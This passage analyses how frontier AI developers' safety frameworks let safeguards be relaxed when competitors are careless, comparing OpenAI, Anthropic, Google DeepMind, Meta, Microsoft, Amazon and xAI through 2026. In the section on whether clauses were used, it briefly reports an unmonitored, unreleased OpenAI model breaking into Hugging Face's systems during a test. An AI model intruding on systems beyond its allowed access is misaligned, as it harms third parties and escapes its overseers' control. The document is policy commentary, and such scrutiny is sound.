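Karnofsky's account fits Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from October 2024 onwards. It fits version 1.0 poorly, because in that version Anthropic warned only of an extreme emergency and refused to use other companies' models as an excuse for its own. Readers in the policy's first year had good reason to think that an ordinary competitor's conduct would not release Anthropic from its promise. Version 3.0 (2026) puts the commitments about competitors in a separate appendix.

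## Clauses that let safeguards be lowered, 2025

OpenAI's first framework had no exception for rivals. The second, published on 15 April 2025, has a short section called "Marginal risk" that covers much the same situation as Anthropic's footnote from six months earlier, in which a competitor goes ahead with a dangerous model and weak safeguards. OpenAI accepted conditions that Anthropic had left out. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon brought competitors into their frameworks less openly, by counting what is already available when they assess the risk of their own models. Outsiders have some chance of noticing if OpenAI uses its clause, but there may be no visible sign when those four companies take competitors into account.

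### The wording of OpenAI's clause

OpenAI begins with the possibility that another frontier developer will "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The clause covers the three areas in which OpenAI sets thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This is a cautious form of step 3 of the replacement argument (that restraint does not lower the risk).

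If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's footnote in two ways. Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already acted. A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model also gives OpenAI no reason to relax its cybersecurity safeguards. But OpenAI did not promise to press the government for regulation, as Anthropic had, or to restore the old safeguards if the rival improved its own.

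OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a shorter version of the clause that differs in substance. It requires the rival to release the system, so a model still in development would not count. OpenAI also promises there to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", which is a stricter test than confirming what the rival did. If several unprotected models are already on the market, one more hardly changes the landscape, but it could still meet the framework's trigger. However, the announcement omits the framework's promise to share information.

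The clause is least clear about Critical models. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such models would need, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had. Goldman and Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical capability, but it is open to interpretation whether the "level of safeguards" that OpenAI may adjust includes the promise to halt. If it does, a reckless competitor could free OpenAI from the firmest commitment in the document.

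### Who could check the four conditions

As in 2023, OpenAI left the final decision with the chief executive or someone he designates. Its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nobody outside the company has a formal role.

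OpenAI has also disbanded the team that would gather the evidence. In late July 2026, it divided the work of its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks, among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. No single team now has the job of comparing a rival's model with OpenAI's thresholds.

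OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is easier to meet than it sounds when the rival's model is already on the market. OpenAI's testers can ask the model for help with a weapon. If they get useful help, they have shown that it has the ability and that its safeguards failed. If it refuses, the trigger has not been met, though they can't tell whether the model is weak or well guarded. Confirmation is harder for an unreleased model, and for a model's security against theft, because outsiders can see neither. OpenAI did not define "rigorously" or promise to publish its evidence. An independent evaluator could show a breach of this requirement by testing the same model and finding it below the threshold, and the rival could do so by publishing proof of its safeguards.

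OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes this assessment itself and gives no figure for "meaningfully". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such events are so rare that OpenAI could break this condition for years before one occurred and revealed it. Outsiders could at most criticise OpenAI's reasoning, and only if OpenAI published it.

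By assumption, the rival has already raised the risk, and OpenAI would presumably measure from that higher level. The condition would then limit the marginal risk of OpenAI's change but not the absolute risk. Even the marginal assessment would have to address the doubts Williams and colleagues raise about whether a second dangerous model adds so little risk.

**Public acknowledgement.** This condition is in principle the easiest to check, because OpenAI has either made a statement or it hasn't. But making no statement would violate the commitment only if OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, which an outsider would most likely learn from an employee. Staff can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation on a model, subject to limits on sensitive information, and can report suspected violations internally. OpenAI also did not say how detailed the acknowledgement would be, so it could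 announce an adjustment without naming the rival or describing the change.

**Safeguards more protective than the rival's.** OpenAI did promise evidence on this point, but did not say who would receive it. The comparison is awkward because one company might be better at making its model refuse dangerous requests and worse at protecting the model's weights, and OpenAI gave no rule for weighing different kinds of safeguards against each other. Outside testers could compare how easily they can get dangerous information from each model, but they would need access to both companies to compare internal security.

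The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than a rival's also sets a minimum that depends on the rival. If a competitor published the weights of a dangerous model, anyone could run it and remove its safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers would be more protective. OpenAI added this condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It would stop OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than the rival, but OpenAI's could still be nearly as weak.

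### A route without conditions

OpenAI may never need the clause, because its ordinary test for safeguards already takes rivals into account. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says the group should base this on how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including public evidence of how those companies protect them.

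If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor protections, the group may find safeguards sufficient that it had previously judged just short, because OpenAI's model now adds less to the risk. OpenAI would not have lowered its requirement, at least on paper, so none of the four conditions would apply. It has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases and information about the safeguards on models past the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise both. This kind of reassessment probably gives OpenAI more room to accept weaker safeguards than the clause that drew the criticism does.

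### Google DeepMind and the rest of the field

In February 2025, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The company described certain measures as recommendations for the industry collectively and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify what would trigger this condition or limit what it could then drop. In the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described its recommended security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", which is not a promise to meet them alone.

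The explicit condition was gone by September. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept the observation behind it, that some of the company's measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The wording is almost unchanged in version 3.1, published in April 2026. The observation is fair for some measures, because if five companies hold models that could help to make a weapon and one of them has weak security, thieves will target that one. But the same is true of most safety measures in any industry, and Google DeepMind no longer says what it would do if other organisations did not provide similar protection.

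Google DeepMind still considers rivals when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one for misuse, such as helping with a cyberattack, the company may release it once safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The factors it considers include what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk.

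Google DeepMind's provision is like OpenAI's ordinary test without the separate clause. Google DeepMind does not have to confirm anything rigorously, announce that it has relied on a rival's model, or stay more protective than that rival.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it treats models that can automate AI research separately. Its listed factors for accepting the release of such a model include how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave, and any related incidents, but not rivals' models. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that comparison with competitors is weakest for loss of control.

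Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, but it may accept a lower level as adequate, for example if that level matches or exceeds the security others apply to similar models. This exception can only lower what the company has to do, because it is an alternative to the company's own recommendation. The phrase "match or exceed" reads like a matching clause only when taken alone. If every developer fell short of the recommended level by the same amount, each could cite the others' security to justify its own.

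*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, credits the 2026 update with raising the recommended security for misuse risks, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The higher recommendation matters because the company would have to justify going below it, though the company itself judges that justification.

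### Tests against what is already available

A developer can make its thresholds depend on rivals without mentioning them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says a company can assess what its model adds either to what people could do at a fixed point in time or to everything available now. The Forum notes that a fixed baseline gives clear benchmarks but could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

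OpenAI measures its thresholds against a fixed baseline. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new model cannot lower OpenAI's rating of its own models. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning people could not already cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing these criteria.

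Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, reserves its most serious rating, at which Meta would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would not qualify for that rating if a competitor's model already enabled the scenario. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines its weapons threshold as a material improvement on other publicly available research or tools. Neither baseline has a fixed date, so both move when other companies release new tools or research.

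A moving baseline like Amazon's affects safeguards earlier than OpenAI's clause does, because it can keep a model from ever reaching the danger threshold. Amazon would then have no safeguard to lower and nothing to explain, whereas under OpenAI's clause the model still counts as dangerous and OpenAI has to explain why it is protecting that model less. This can happen even if the rival was not careless. If several companies in turn release models that each add a little to what was available before, every one may pass its own company's test while the total risk keeps growing.

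xAI is the exception among the large American developers. Williams and colleagues did not include it among the six companies they found comparing risk with competitors' models. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set its main test for misuse as a ceiling on how often its model answers dangerous requests, fewer than one in twenty. A competitor's release does not change that figure. The test can be criticised for other reasons, since a patient attacker may need only one answer, but it measures xAI's model by itself.

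| Company | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | Restraint | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in that area | Falls | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards stay above the rival's |
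| Google DeepMind (September 2025, April 2026) | Similar public models have few safeguards, or other companies' security is no better | Google DeepMind | It may accept the risk of a release, or security below its recommended level | Falls | The comparison of release safeguards covers misuse only |
| Meta (February 2025) | Others' tools already enable the catastrophic scenario | Meta | The model avoids the rating at which Meta would stop development | Falls | No duty to announce the comparison |
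| Microsoft (February 2025) | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Microsoft | The model's assessed risk is lower | Falls | No duty to announce the comparison |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research or tools already give similar help | Amazon | The model stays below the threshold | Falls | No duty to announce the comparison |
| xAI (August 2025) | None in its main misuse test | xAI | The same ceiling applies whatever rivals do | Unchanged | Not applicable |

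### The criticism of OpenAI's clause

Goldman and Kahn published their article the day after OpenAI's announcement and quoted the sentence in which OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. They omitted the conditions that followed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also predicted a race to the bottom. He thought the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

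Neither Marcus nor Tegmark addressed the conditions, at least in what *Fortune* printed. Marcus's point holds despite the conditions, because readers of the 2025 framework can no longer believe, as readers of the 2023 version could, that OpenAI's limits apply whatever its competitors do. Tegmark objected to the whole race to build superhuman AI, so better conditions would not have satisfied him.

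In the article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a particular purpose. He is sometimes counted among the clause's critics, but this complaint was not about the clause. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

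Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, was generally scathing about the document, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called the section on marginal risk "good". He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but he thought a promise to announce that it was lowering safeguards, and to share evidence, was better than no promise. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards were ever inadequate. A company that has made only an absolute promise has a strong motive to hide that it is breaking it.

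This is a good argument, but it depends on OpenAI having no easier way to avoid its commitments, and Stein-Perlman himself doubted that. He thought the framework was too weak to constrain the company in any case, because OpenAI had not said how much assurance its safeguards must give. He expected that the leadership would do what it wanted and that neither the advisory group nor the board would stop it. If he was right, OpenAI would have little reason to use a clause that requires a public admission.

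Goldman and Kahn reported no reply from OpenAI to these criticisms. OpenAI came closest to an answer in the framework, where it presented its promise to stay more protective as a guard against a race to the bottom. In 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed a different remedy. It called on the leading developers to adopt common capability thresholds and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. With this proposal, OpenAI accepted the critics' view that competitive pressure is a problem. If the other developers agreed to it, a relaxation clause would be largely unnecessary.

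### Whether anyone has used a relaxation clause

Judging by public statements, no developer had invoked a relaxation clause by late 2026. Anthropic announced no use of its footnote before it replaced the policy in February 2026. In May 2025 it had instead applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

OpenAI's clearest occasion to use such a clause came in the summer of 2026, when it was preparing a model called Astra. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level, and said that the model required stronger safeguards. The explanation did not cite a rival's conduct as a reason. By then, OpenAI had also paused some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that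 OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, which could have been a reason to relax safeguards.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of vetted customers. The framework already allows restricted access as a safeguard, so OpenAI did not need the clause for this release either.

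Critics have accused OpenAI of applying too few safeguards to its models, but the company has not cited competitors in explaining those cases. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, Goldman and Kahn noted. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Because neither explanation relied on a competitor's actions, OpenAI did not have to make the admission that its clause requires.

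OpenAI promised to announce any lowering of its safeguards, so the lack of an announcement is moderately good evidence that it has not lowered them. It may have done so and broken that promise, but more people would have had to keep quiet. Silence is almost no evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because they make their comparisons within assessments, and a rival's model could have changed the result of one without anyone outside the company knowing. The same is true of the baseline risk that OpenAI's advisory group considers before every release.

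### The rewritten Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. It gave no date or draft. Constantin described the change as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

No new edition appears to have followed by mid-November. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, two weeks after the announcement, it used the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement. The update was later than planned, as OpenAI had expected in the 2025 text to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices that a rewritten framework would presumably contain. These include safety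 cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

The relaxation clause of April 2025 therefore still stands, and OpenAI has not said whether it will keep it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has no clause about rivals. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. This is a weak sign that OpenAI may drop the relaxation clause. But OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, which contains that clause, and wrote when announcing the new document that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

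## Anthropic's policy of February 2026 and its commitments about competitors

In 2025 OpenAI kept its general promise about safeguards but added an exception for cases where rivals are careless. In February 2026 Anthropic instead dropped its general promise to pause, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made some smaller promises that hold whatever competitors do, and listed the circumstances in which competitors' conduct would oblige it to do more. It also deleted the October 2024 footnote that had let it lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, which was no longer needed without the promise to pause.

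### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer requires the company to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. The company withdrew promises about future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, but GovAI points out that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, which it had come to find "overly rigid", and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

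Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone may gain nothing or make things worse. Under the old policy, Anthropic aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to" what others did. It now argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that a lone pause could raise this risk because the careful developer would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace.

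This reasoning depends on a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

It also depends on how much influence a developer loses by falling behind, and Anthropic's statements on this conflict. After the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark appears in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company is better able to draw competitors towards good practice, but that a company that isn't leading can still do so "to some extent". If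 he is right, Anthropic would lose some of its influence by pausing, but not all of it.

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

For each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic now publishes two lists: its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the steps it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says it will promote these industry-wide recommendations by example and advocacy but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

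| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping well-resourced groups to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
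| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

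For existing weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation anyway, though it gives no guarantee. The two lists differ much more for new weapons and automated research, where the recommended security is roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes this level as protection against theft by states. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. About its own conduct, Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk and cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

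Some of Anthropic's own plans are goals rather than hard commitments. Many of these come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets on which the company grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met at least one target early. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It had only moderate confidence of doing so by the January 2027 deadline, but reported finishing on 6 October. Anthropic judged the result itself, however, and GovAI complains that the company is "grading its own homework". GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its unilateral commitments.

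GovAI describes the main change as a different starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If all developers knew exactly what the others were doing, the two policies might lead to much the same safeguards. They differ most when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, which is most of the time, because uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the stronger ones.

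### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic sets out when it would go further in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and no competitor will do so soon | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
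| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about every one of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

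A "highly capable" model is one that passes the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon but could not transform AI research would therefore trigger neither duty to delay.

When Anthropic is in the lead, the appendix works as a lead condition and closely follows the logic of the replacement argument. One developer's restraint gains the most time when nobody else will soon do what it holds off from doing, and Anthropic promises restraint in that case. But the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. With mixed evidence, the duty would probably never begin.

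A delay also shortens the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead and treated three months as the smallest significant lead. If its rivals kept up their pace, it could delay for six months at most, even if its safety argument was not ready by then. Anthropic has not defined "significant lead" or "soon". The clause also gives it a reason to conclude privately that the race is close, while a company selling shares has good reason to tell investors that it is ahead.

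In the scenario with careful competitors, Anthropic must match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. The clause addresses the fear that a careless rival will gain ground by applying only when there is no such rival, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty, however careful the others are. A secretive company could have the same effect, since Anthropic can hardly have strong evidence about safeguards that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic says it hopes other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, as it intends to do itself. The clause gives careful competitors a reason to publish more, because doing so could oblige Anthropic to match them.

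General upleveling is the easiest of the three to trigger. It takes only one competitor, applies to models of any ability, and does not depend on who is ahead. The cost test compares a safeguard's cost to Anthropic with its cost to the competitor, so an expensive safeguard still counts if it costs the competitor as much. OpenAI's costly monitoring of its own models in 2026 might qualify if Anthropic's monitoring were significantly worse. GovAI welcomed this commitment and urged other companies to copy it. But Anthropic need only make "a significant effort", and an outsider would find it hard to show that it had not done so.

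### The race that no scenario covers

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both within a few months of a highly capable model. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, so the lead condition does not apply. The rival cannot make a strong argument for safety, so the matching clause does not apply either. Anthropic might have to copy a better safeguard from another company, but it would not have to wait until it had done so. It would still have to carry out its own plans, but could otherwise decide for itself.

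OpenAI's Charter has the same gap, but the company's 2025 clause at least requires it to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites. Anthropic has no equivalent rule, although its promise to keep its ASL-3 protections sets a minimum for weapons-related safeguards that stays in place even if a rival weakens its own.

A careless company can have this effect without being a serious contender. Suppose Anthropic and another careful developer are in the lead, with a reckless company four months behind. If four months counts as "soon", the reckless company's presence releases Anthropic from its duty to match the other careful developer. If that developer had adopted the same clause, it would be released too, and both could go ahead with weaker safeguards than either would have accepted without the reckless company.

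Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its best judgment.

### Going ahead on the strength of marginal risk

If a race falls outside all of the scenarios, the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models are already making the world dangerous. Anthropic must then explain its decision in a Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally.

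The extra duties apply when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk. The Risk Report must then also cover:

- what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
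- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including for safety research and policy work;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then share it with the Board and the Trust.

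Anthropic now has to give a much fuller account than the 2024 footnote required, and the trustees can refuse their approval. But the footnote required Anthropic to lobby, while the new policy only requires it to report on its lobbying. Anthropic also set no limit on how much risk the trustees and directors may accept. OpenAI may not use its clause if doing so would meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, whereas Anthropic could meet every requirement by reporting that the risk is high and explaining why it went ahead anyway.

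The approval rule has two gaps. First, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer may be the one who decides whether the marginal argument played a major role, and therefore whether the decision goes to someone else. Second, the Board and the trustees approve the Risk Report, not the model. Since Risk Reports do not come out with each release, Anthropic could in principle deploy a model some months before the Board and the trustees saw the argument for it.

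Anthropic does not appear to have relied on this procedure so far. In its *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the case on misaligned models rests on eight claims, none of which involves a comparison with a competitor. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed about the models that existed on 15 July, after seeing a private version of the report. A company that considers the risk low in absolute terms does not need a marginal argument. The evidence is less direct for weapons, but Anthropic expects its existing protections to be enough for the more basic threshold.

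### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. It left the three scenarios and the marginal risk procedure as they were but changed some of the rules and definitions around them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer even in cases outside the appendix's three scenarios. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification, which seems fair, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The addition corrects the impression that Anthropic would hold back only in those scenarios, but it doesn't create a duty, and nobody outside the company can see whether it has strongly considered a pause. Anthropic did put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 (Gangwar,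 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

Later that April, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. If the trustees ever have to approve a decision based on marginal risk, they can now get advice from reviewers that management did not choose on its own.

In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons. The test is now whether a model can substitute for scarce experts whom a team would have to recruit if, for example, the best AI models available were those of 2023. This baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's, which is set at 2021.

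The most important revisions for the scenarios were to the automated research threshold, because it decides which models are highly capable. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In version 3.1, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress was accelerating dramatically, probably because of automated research.

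Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as twice the normal rate of progress, or two years' progress in one year. If developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the annual gain would be ninefold, and the threshold would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

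Version 3.1 required the actual rate of progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, also requires it to be double the fastest rate that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The difference matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate, the model meets the version 3.1 requirement. It does not meet the version 3.4 requirement, because progress is no faster than before.

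Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at a growing rate. In the imagined case, progress might continue at its old rate. That is a sensible reason for the change, but the higher threshold also makes the lead condition and the matching clause harder to trigger, and AI systems could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before either applied.

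No later version of the policy had appeared by mid-November 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company was considering an update to preserve human control over frontier model development.

### Crossing the threshold, November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to state that it had met the automated research threshold. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it might imminently meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. Anthropic based the new determination on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model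 to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

METR's researchers had come close to the same conclusion from outside Anthropic. They thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Figures in the private version of the August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's account of the review, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. A wider METR study, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the recent pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared that study with the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Both of Anthropic's duties to delay therefore depend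 on whether an uncertain estimate is above or below two.

The determination does not settle whether those duties now apply. Both concern highly capable models, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 isn't one. The lead condition also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the company did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them. Even if such a model is imminent, neither duty applies unless Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or strong evidence that all the competitors who will are careful. Zinner's account of the filing mentions no finding about competitors. Unless Anthropic has evidence that it hasn't published, it is probably in the gap between the scenarios, where its own plans apply but neither duty to delay does.

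Outsiders cannot check this. According to METR, the material that Anthropic removed from its published study included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the removals to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended this as a trade-off in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. If that report covers the appendix, it will be the first public test of how the company judges its competitors.

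### The dispute over the dropped promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to TIME when the company announced it, saying that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. GovAI reports that Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version and stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken. He defended the change by arguing that the highest level of security on RAND's scale was not yet possible and that sufficient regulation did not look likely. If he was right on both points, a developer that promised to wait for such security would be promising to stop indefinitely while its competitors remained free to continue.

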